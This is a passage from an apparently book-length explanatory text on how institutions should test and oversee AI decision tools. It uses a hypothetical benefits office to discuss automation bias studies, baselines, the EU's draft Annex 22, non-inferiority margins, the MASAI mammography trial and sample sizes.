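| Decides | The claimant, on appeal | Nobody | TCL3 | High risk |

Having a tool sort claims is no safer than having it decide them when the risk is a missed error. Offices tend to describe sorting as the cautious choice because a person makes every adverse decision. That protects claimants under suspicion, but it gives no protection against wrong payments.

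The low rating in the top row holds only if the officer keeps reading the files in full. If she starts to skim them because the program has already read them, the program has reduced a required step, in the aviation sense, even though nobody decided that it should.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

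*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known experiment on commission, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, along with later work. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These numbers don't describe ordinary practice, since the AI was fake, nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong and no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap is the loss of a correct hint.

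Training does not reliably stop people from following a tool's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

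Other experiments find much smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their performance overall. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that earlier medical studies found. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and the experts more reliant on the AI. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

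People can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public on an identification task, and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A checker who distrusts the tool may reject correct flags, and this can look like independent judgment. But the experiment tested only errors of commission, and omission is the more dangerous error for an office that sorts its files.

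*Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, directly tested how readers perform when an AI tool misses a cancer. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the tool's false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The harm therefore came from the cancers the tool failed to flag rather than from its false alarms. The study was small and deliberately included many of the tool's errors, but unlike Dratsch's experiment, it shows how the same people did on the same cases without help.

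If benefits officers read every file and behaved like these radiologists, they would find 213 of the 300 faulty claims that the tool misses if they worked without it, but only 117 if they worked with it. The true figures could be better or worse, because checking claims differs from reading mammograms. But the calculation shows why an office can't measure how well its officers do without the tool and assume that they will do as well with it.

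A person and a machine may also miss the same things. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which an AI acted as first reader and a person as second. The person missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 observations, and in 32 of those the AI had missed it too. In the other 13, the AI had marked the cancer and the person dismissed it. Some of the cancers missed by both were probably just hard to see, but they still matter to an institution that relies on the second reader to catch what the first misses. Two checkers who each miss 10% of errors let through only 1% if their misses are independent, but as many as 10% if they miss the same ones.

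How many errors human reviewers catch depends heavily on the task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors deliberately planted to test them. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that clinicians' editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of nearly nine in ten. A fluent, plausible but wrong message is much harder for a doctor to spot than a garbled drug name in the notes of a visit they attended.

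### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Legislators have mostly assumed that human checking works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found none that required anyone to test, before a system went live, whether people could oversee it.

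Green argues that people generally can't check an algorithm's recommendations reliably. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk-score recommendations, typically by detaining people recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In an experiment by Green and Chen, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises, a risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. Green also argues that explaining the algorithm's reasoning does not solve the problem, because explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

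There is also a difficulty of principle. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, fits this worry. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had the better answers within reach and gained almost nothing from them. (The trial did not establish why, and GPT-4 is by now an old model.)

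Green also argues that requiring human oversight does harm if the oversight doesn't work. It reassures the public about tools that should never have been approved, and it shifts blame to the person using them. After Detroit police arrested a man on a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders chose to use it, and no detective could have corrected that decision.

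*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, an interdisciplinary reply from 2024, reads the evidence as mixed and concludes that researchers should work out what makes oversight effective. Later findings strengthen its case. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. When experts did their own kind of work, the bias was much weaker or absent. A trial in ordinary clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors simply copied the AI's assessments into their notes.

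Interface design can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the Pakistani study's design with 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The traffic light is also an unverified tool, so an aviation engineer would want evidence for it too.

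How easily people can check the output explains much of the disagreement. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot, but a judge has nothing to check a risk score against, because nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps where checking is easy and disappoints where checking takes the same reasoning as doing the task. A benefits officer who reads "the payslip shows £1,400 a month and the form says £1,040" can check this in a minute. If she gets only "risk score 0.73", she has nothing to check it against, like the judge.

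The reply refutes the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it doesn't undermine Green's remedy. Green would keep people involved but require an agency to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with its own practitioners, that they can oversee the algorithm. The agency would then publish the results for democratic approval before using the tool. The default assumption would be that oversight does not work. This matches TD3 in the car standard, and it seems the right default for any institution that has to answer for its results, since studies of other people doing other tasks give catch rates from a quarter to nine tenths. Green adds that even perfect checking would not make an unjust use of an algorithm acceptable, and testing cannot answer that objection.

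### The 300 claims that nobody opens

Human checking can correct only the output that somebody reviews. At the benefits office, officers read only the claims that the tool flags. Even if they cleared all 4,900 false alarms and confirmed all 1,700 errors, the 300 faulty claims that the tool passed would still go through.

If *c* is the tool's catch rate and *h* is the share of correctly flagged errors that officers confirm, the catch rate of the whole process is

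$$c \times h = 0.85 \times 0.90 = 0.765$$

when officers confirm 90%. They then find 1,530 of the 2,000 faulty claims, fewer than the tool flagged. Human review of flags protects honest claimants from false accusations, which is a very good reason to have it. But it can't raise the catch rate above the tool's own 85%, and every careless dismissal lowers it.

Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could tell when a particular alert was wrong, but not how many sepsis cases the model had missed.

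An office that wants to recover missed claims has to open some files that the tool has passed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food benefit. An AI compares the documents in each file and flags specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown, so together they fix 64% of the visible errors. The AI can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because it leaves no trace in the file. Staff therefore check all the flags and then the unflagged cases, starting with those that a separate statistical model rates as most likely to contain an error. Reviewing by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as this combination. The AI's accuracy is an assumption, but the reason for checking unflagged cases doesn't depend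 on it.

The benefits office can use its random sample of 3,400 passed claims to estimate how many the tool wrongly passes, but the sample catches only about 11 of the 300 it misses. Sending officers to the riskiest passed claims would probably catch more, but would not give a fair estimate of the total. The office could do some of each, as long as it keeps the results separate. SNAP already does something similar, since states must re-examine a random sample of cases in depth, including fresh interviews, whatever other reviews they run.

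### What makes a human check count

How much a human check should reduce the burden of proof is a matter of arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool makes an error and *h* the share of those errors that people catch. A share *e*(1 − *h*) then gets through. If the institution can tolerate a share *r*, the tool has to satisfy

$$e \le \frac{r}{1-h}$$

Suppose the office can tolerate errors in 1% of cases. With no human check, the tool can err in at most 1%. If reviewers are as good as the doctors who read AI-drafted messages, the limit rises to only 1.3% to 1.5%. If they are as good as the clinicians who corrected dictated notes, it rises to about 8%. For files that nobody opens, *h* is zero and the limit stays at 1%.

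So an institution has to create the conditions for a high *h*, then measure it. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework published in 2026, counts both catching errors and taking over from the system as effective oversight, and these need different preparation. To catch errors, a checker first needs time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If managers expect an officer to clear 40 files in a working day of seven and a half hours, she has about 11 minutes for each, including the ones that need a phone call. The authorisation should state how long a proper check takes, and when the queue no longer allows that much time, the office should stop treating human checking as a reason to demand less proof.

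Reviewers also need to be able to do the task without the tool. Experience reduced but did not eliminate the effect of bad advice in both the mammography and pathology experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, which is more useful than a warning. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on a system, but the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about such risks and still followed bad advice.

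Officers need real authority to overrule the tool. An officer may have the formal right to reject a flag and still avoid doing so if each rejection needs a supervisor's signature and counts against her daily total. The same book says that overriding the tool should not harm an officer's career. Requiring a set number of overrides would be no better. An officer who agrees with a tool that is right 95% of the time may be doing her job well, though some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. The institution has to find out who was right in each disagreement before it can learn much from the number of them.

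That requires measuring how many of the program's errors the officers catch. Over several months, the office can put files with planted errors into the normal queue without telling the officers which they are. Some should contain a false discrepancy that the program has reported. If officers also read files that the program has passed, others should contain a real discrepancy that it has missed. The office should report the two results separately, because Taib's radiologists got better at one and worse at the other. The planted errors should resemble the program's own, which officers may overlook even if they easily catch crude fakes. Some regulators are moving in this direction. Draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines would require monitoring of the human operator where a company has tested the tool less. In British audit, the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*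 (2026) names automation bias as a possible cause of poor decisions by the person in the loop.

If the officers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the office can count on their review to catch only about 30% of errors, whatever its procedures require. It can try to raise that rate, for example by having officers record their own judgment before they see the program's output, which Green lists among the more promising ideas. Until a new measurement shows that the change has worked, the program has to meet nearly the same standard as it would without human checking.

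## What should the tool be compared with?

A baseline is the performance of whatever an institution compares its tool with. The benefits office could compare its tool's 85% catch rate with several baselines. Suppose officers who read a file in full catch 90% of serious errors. If they could read all 100,000 claims, they would find 1,800 of the 2,000 faulty ones. The office has staff for only 10,000 random checks, which would cover about 200 faulty claims, and officers would find about 180 of them. With no checking, they would find none.

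| Process | Files officers read | Faulty claims found | Found per 100 files read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full manual review | 100,000 | 1,800 | 1.8 |
| Tool flags, officers confirm every real error | 6,600 | 1,700 | 25.8 |
| Tool flags, officers confirm 90% of real errors | 6,600 | 1,530 | 23.2 |
| Random checks | 10,000 | 180 | 1.8 |
| No checking | 0 | 0 | n/a |

The tool flags 1,700 errors, more than any alternative the office can staff would find but fewer than a full review, which the office cannot staff. The fairer figure for comparison is 1,530, because the 1,800 and the 180 already allow for officers missing one error in ten. The tool also wrongly flags 4,900 files. Random checks would open even more files without errors, about 9,800, but they don't place claimants under suspicion or select any group more often than another.

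### Which baseline answers which question

Comparing the tool with no checking shows whether it does more good than harm. Nearly any tool finds more errors than no checking would, so this comparison is informative only if the office also counts the money the tool takes to run and any harm it causes, such as delays. If every flag delayed a payment by three weeks and most of the errors were worth a few pounds, the office might do better to check nothing.

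To decide whether to use the tool this year, the office should compare it with the best available alternative. Random checking is a weak comparison because experienced officers know which claims tend to go wrong. Suppose that 10,000 claims come from people who changed jobs during the year and that 8% of those contain a serious error. Officers who read only those files would find 720 faulty claims without any software. The tool would still find more, but its advantage would shrink from 1,350 claims to 810. A vendor who reports only the comparison with random selection is crediting the tool with some gains that a simple rule could achieve.

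Full manual review is the right baseline for what the office tells other people about the tool. To say that a screened claim is as safe as one an officer has read, the office has to compare the tool with an officer's reading, even though it could never afford to have officers read every claim. The same comparison shows how many more faulty claims the office would catch with more staff, here 270 a year.

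An institution makes a mistake if it tests its tool against random checks and then reports the result as if the tool had matched a full review.

### Measuring the people

"Human performance" can mean several levels of accuracy. In a Danish screening population, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* found that the first radiologist to read a mammogram caught 63.7% of cancers, while the full process, with two readers and arbitration, caught 73.9%. An AI that caught 70% would therefore detect more cancers than the first radiologist but fewer than the full process.

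An institution can compare the tool with several baselines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with the first reader, the second reader and their consensus on 115,973 cases. The AI caught a larger share of cancers than any of the three, and its specificity was within a preset margin of five percentage points of theirs. It found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, against the first reader's 5.5%. The institution would have to decide whether finding about two more cancers per 1,000 women justifies recalling about ten more women.

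People's measured accuracy also depends on the test setting. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers, whereas ordinary screening had caught 61% of the same ones, but their specificity was 67%, compared with 98% in ordinary screening. Radiologists apparently call more images suspicious when they expect half of them to show cancer. If the benefits office gave its officers a test pack in which half the files were faulty, it would probably overestimate both their catch rate and their false alarm rate. Planting errors in the normal queue would give a more realistic baseline.

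### Europe's draft rule for medicines factories

In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on *Annex 22*, a draft about AI in drug manufacturing. It applies to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that accepts or rejects products. Under its "No decrease" clause, a model's acceptance criteria should be "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces". The draft adds that the company should therefore know how well the old process performs.

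Drapeau (2026) says in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. (GMP is good manufacturing practice, the body of rules that the annex would join.) Drapeau offers no survey to support this, but it seems plausible. The benefits office's 90% is also only an assumption until somebody measures it.

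Under the draft, an expert in the process is responsible for defining the criteria, which must be documented and approved before acceptance testing begins. The company must also investigate and justify any failure to meet them and any test data it left unused. Without such rules, a team that sees disappointing results can usually find some other measure on which the tool looks good.

Averages can hide a failure too, so the draft tells companies to divide the cases into subgroups where relevant, for example by site, equipment or type of defect. The test data must include every subgroup, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence, and the criteria may differ between them. Suppose that 200 of the benefits office's 2,000 faulty claims come from self-employed people. The tool could catch 1,640 of the other 1,800 and only 60 of these 200, and its overall catch rate would still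 be 85%:

| Faulty claims | Tool catches | Officers would catch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employed and other claimants (1,800) | 1,640 (91%) | 1,620 (90%) |
| Self-employed claimants (200) | 60 (30%) | 180 (90%) |

The tool is slightly better than an officer on most claims but useless on those from self-employed people. An office with these figures could send those claims to officers and let the tool screen the rest.

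Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a real failure of this kind in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to grade the risk of departures from its manufacturing procedures. At one site, the tool never graded anything above medium. It had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the tool gave low scores when it didn't find words such as "sterile". The quality team had approved every grade because each looked plausible on its own. Reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site.

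The "no decrease" standard is harder to apply at the benefits office than in a factory whose staff already inspect every vial. Per file, the old process catches 90% of errors and the tool catches 85%, so the tool fails. Per year, the old process finds 180 faulty claims and the new one finds 1,530, so the tool passes easily. Both measures are reasonable. The office should use the yearly figure to decide whether to adopt the tool, and the per-file figure to decide whether it may call a screened claim "reviewed".

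### Language models under the draft

The draft sets requirements besides performance. It covers only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", however well they perform. In less critical work, companies may use them if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

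Drapeau explains why language models fit the draft's other rules badly. A company that rents a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it can't prove that its test cases were absent from them. The vendor may also change the model after the test, and the company can't test for a change it doesn't know about. Varying output seems a weaker reason for exclusion, because a company can measure the variation by running the same case many times. Drapeau also points out that drug companies have always relied on people, who give different answers on different days too, and that they manage this by qualifying staff for particular tasks and monitoring their work.

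The exclusion may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to a meeting summary from the European Medicines Agency, EMA (2026), and the agency reported support for allowing generative AI. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to reconsider the exclusion. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the questions it put to experts, including how reliably safeguards can catch invented data and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the Commission. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November, so the "no decrease" clause could change too.

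### Testing for "not much worse"

Read strictly, "no decrease" rules out some sensible bargains. An office might accept a tool that misses slightly more errors if it frees officers to visit claimants who need help with their forms. A non-inferiority test allows for this by asking whether the new process is worse than the old one by no more than a margin set in advance. If *p* is the catch rate and δ (delta) is the margin, the test chooses between two hypotheses:

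$$H_0:\; p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}} \ge \delta \qquad\qquad H_1:\; p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}} < \delta$$

The starting assumption, H₀, is that the new process is unacceptably worse, and the data have to overturn it. In practice a statistician estimates the shortfall, calculates a 95% confidence interval around it, and checks that even the pessimistic end lies below the margin. If the office tries the old and new processes on separate random samples of *n* faulty claims each, the condition is approximately

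$$(\hat p_{\text{old}} - \hat p_{\text{new}}) + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{\text{old}}(1-\hat p_{\text{old}}) + \hat p_{\text{new}}(1-\hat p_{\text{new}})}{n}} \;<\; \delta$$

where the hats mark rates measured in the samples.

Suppose the office wants to know whether the tool's flags are nearly as good as an officer's reading, and sets a margin of ten percentage points. Officers catch 90% of the errors in their sample and the tool catches 85% in its own. With 200 faulty claims in each sample, the interval for the shortfall runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points. The tool fails, because it might be more than ten points worse. With 400 in each, the upper end falls to about 9.6 and the tool passes. (How many cases a test needs is a subject in itself.)

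An ordinary significance test on the smaller samples would have found "no significant difference" between the tool and the officers, since the interval includes zero. Vendors often quote such results as proof that the two are equal. But a very small study rarely finds a significant difference, even when the tool is much worse. A non-inferiority test removes this incentive to use small samples.

The office should also measure the catch rate of the whole process, including the officers' review. If officers confirm 90% of the tool's correct flags, the catch rate is 76.5%, which is 13.5 points below that of a full reading and well outside the margin. The office should set a separate margin for false alarms, because a tool that flagged every claim would have a perfect catch rate.

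### Who should set the margin

A margin of ten points means accepting up to 200 more missed errors a year out of 2,000. Statistics can show whether a tool stays within that limit, but people have to judge whether the limit is tolerable. The vendor and the managers who chose the tool should not make that judgment, because a wide margin benefits them. Under Annex 22, an expert in the process, who knows which errors cause harm, would define the criteria. That isn't quite enough for a public office, where the official who will have to answer to the parliamentary committee should approve the margin after hearing from claims officers and claimants, and publish the reasons before the test starts.

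Two mistakes can make a margin meaningless. One is choosing it without checking how much the old process achieves. The office's random checks find 180 of 2,000 faulty claims, or 9%, so even a tool that found nothing could pass with a ten-point margin against that baseline. The other is comparing each new tool only with the last one. Three replacements in a row, each five points worse than the one before, would lower the catch rate by 15 points without failing a test. The office can prevent this by comparing every new tool with the original measurement of the officers.

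### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, and Lund University (2026) notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' reading without missing more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, in *The Lancet*) reports the trial's main outcome. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women to this process or to standard double reading. The analysis covered 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported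 Mammography Screening*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one scheduled screening and the next. The margin was 20%, as the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer states. Given the rate under standard reading, this would allow about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. Sánchez brings together the results from the trial's successive reports:

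| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. With a limit of 1.15, the same results would not have shown non-inferiority, which is a good reason to record the limit beforehand.

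The interval cancer rate is a safer measure to judge by than sensitivity, although the rise in sensitivity looks more impressive. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Some tumours found at screening would never have caused illness, and finding more of these would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. Screening can lower the interval cancer rate only by finding cancers that would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer. There are some encouraging signs that the extra detections matter, though the comparisons are only descriptive. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 interval cancers at stage T2 or higher, compared with 48.

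Sensitivity was also higher in the AI group among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see. It was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

The baseline was good because it was the process Swedish women would otherwise have had, applied to real patients with the usual rate of cancer. The trial compared one complete process with another, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so its result doesn't support a hospital that wants the AI to read alone. A country that uses only one reader would have to make its own comparison, and would probably find a smaller saving.

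### When nobody knows the right answer

A mammogram eventually has a right answer, because the cancer either appears or it doesn't. Other judgements have none that anyone can look up, such as whether a claimant's letter gives a satisfactory explanation for a late form. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to test a language model on such tasks. It uses people's agreement with one another as the baseline and works as follows:

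1. At least three people label the same random sample of cases, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The tester sets one person's labels aside. For each case, the model's score is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model. The excluded person gets a score in the same way.
3. The tester works out how often the model's score was at least as high as the person's (ρ<sub>model</sub>) and how often the person's was at least as high as the model's (ρ<sub>person</sub>). Ties count towards both.
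4. A paired t-test checks whether the model has done well enough against that person, which means rejecting the hypothesis that ρ<sub>model</sub> ≤ ρ<sub>person</sub> − ε. The term ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the higher cost and effort of using people.
5. The tester repeats this for each person and applies a correction, because running several tests gives the model several chances to win by luck.
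6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three benefits officers and a language model judge 100 letters, and the office compares the model with the first officer by how well each agrees with the other two. The model agrees better on 8 letters, the first officer agrees better on 16, and they tie on 76. Ties count for both, so ρ<sub>model</sub> is 0.84 and ρ<sub>person</sub> is 0.92, which puts the model eight percentage points behind her.

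Calderon and colleagues tried the method on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within tasks. When the models rated pictures of skin lesions, they all passed on colour features but struggled with shape. This variation is another argument for Annex 22's subgroup rule.

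The test measures whether a model agrees with people, not whether it is right. The paper proves that the ideal model for a task with fixed categories always gives the majority's answer. If all the officers miss the same kind of evasive letter, a model that also misses it will do well, and one that flags it will lose points. A model is less likely to pass when people disagree a great deal, as scientific peer reviewers do, because the noise makes it hard to show that the model agrees with the group any better than a person does.

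Rare problems are a bigger difficulty for the basic test. About two in 100 benefits claims are faulty. A program that called every claim sound would catch neither of them, but it would match a perfect officer on the other 98. It would be only two points behind overall and would comfortably pass the test with an ε of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version for unbalanced labels. An office looking for rare errors should use that version or, better, directly measure the share of errors the tool catches.

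### Putting need into the standard

The condition in step 4 has the form of a non-inferiority test, with ε as the margin. The paper sets ε at 0.1 when the model would replace crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so the model may fall further behind people who cost more.

In the example of the letters, with this allowance (ε) set at 0.2, the model's eight-point deficit is small enough for it to win against the first officer (the p-value is about 0.008). With ε at 0.1, it doesn't win (about 0.34). If the comparisons with the other two officers come out the same way, the model passes at 0.2 and fails at 0.1 on the same letters.

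Calderon and colleagues describe a win as a significant advantage for the model after accounting for the cost-benefit trade-off. A summary can easily omit that condition, and a manager who reads that the model "won against all three officers" is unlikely to guess that each officer agreed with her colleagues more often than the model did. The office should report that gap in agreement alongside the result.

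It is also doubtful that expensive experts should always bring a larger allowance. Institutions often pay for experts because mistakes in the task are serious, which would be a reason for a smaller one. The paper suggests requiring a larger share of wins in high-stakes work, but ε still grows with the cost of the people. This allowance is also harder to interpret than the margin on a catch rate. Ten points of catch rate are 200 faulty claims a year, while nobody outside the office can easily say what 0.2 on a scale of relative agreement means for claimants.

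Even so, ε improves on the plain argument from necessity because it puts a number on how much weaker agreement the office will accept given the shortage of officers. The office's managers have to defend that number. If they set it at 0.2 and later hire more officers, so large an allowance becomes harder to justify, and the office should test the model again. A committee that finds 0.2 too generous can ask for the result at 0.1.

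## How many test cases are enough?

The benefits office's tool caught 85% of faulty claims both times it was tested, but it failed its non-inferiority test with 200 faulty claims in each sample and passed with 400. A small test can't prove much, however good the result looks. This is easiest to forget when the tool makes no mistakes, but a tool that is wrong one time in five still has about an 11% chance of getting ten cases in a row right.

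### The rule of three

Suppose the tool wrongly flags a share *p* of sound claims, and the office tries it on *n* sound claims picked at random. The chance that it handles any one of them correctly is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it handles all of them correctly is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The ceiling on *p*, at 95% confidence, is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

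$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. This is the rule of three: if *n* test cases show no error, the true error rate could still be about 3/*n*. For very small samples the shortcut is too pessimistic (it gives 30% for ten cases), so this table uses the exact formula:

| Cases tested, with no errors | True error rate could be as high as | Errors this would mean in 1,000 cases |
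|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 159 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

If the tool makes one error in the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two errors it becomes about 6.3. To show an error rate below 0.1%, the office therefore needs about 3,000 cases if the tool gets them all right and about 4,700 if it gets one wrong. The office should fix the number of cases in advance, because otherwise someone can stop the test while the error count is still zero.

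The arithmetic holds only if the test cases are independent and resemble the ones the tool will handle in use. A hundred letters drafted by the same welfare adviser are closer to one independent case than to a hundred. The cases must also be new to the tool. A vendor who fixes the software after each failure and reruns the same files will eventually reach zero errors, but that result will show very little about how the tool will handle next month's claims.

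### Severe errors and subgroups need their own samples

The number of relevant cases in a test depends on what the office is measuring. Of 3,000 claims picked at random, about 2,940 are sound and 60 are faulty. If the tool makes no mistakes, the office can put an upper limit of about 0.1% on its false alarm rate, but the limit on the share of faulty claims it misses is nearly 5%.

Severe errors are even harder to test for. Suppose one claim in 1,000 contains an error so large that the office will later demand a ruinous repayment from the household. A random sample of 3,000 claims would include about three of these. Even if the tool catches all three, it might miss up to 63% of such errors in use. To lower that limit to 5%, the tool would have to catch all of about 60 severe errors, and the office would need to draw about 60,000 random claims to find that many. The office should instead collect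 severe errors from old case files or plant errors of that kind. These cases can show how well the tool catches severe errors, but not how common such errors are or how often the tool raises a false alarm.

The same applies to groups of people. In the earlier example, the tool missed 140 of the 200 faulty claims from self-employed people. If the tool passes 4,800 claims from this group in a year, the office's random sample of 3,400 passed claims would contain about 175 of them. About five of those would be faulty, too few to reveal much. If the office instead drew 600 of its checks from the self-employed group alone, it would expect to find 17 or 18 faulty claims and could hardly overlook the problem.

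### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026 the chairs of the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected papers based on the results of an automated detector. The track takes papers that argue for a view. Its policy required people to write the text, with AI used only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and authors had to declare at submission how they had used it. According to the chairs' own account (NeurIPS, 2026), they ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review and said they would reject another 123 (12.7%) unless the authors provided evidence of substantial human work.

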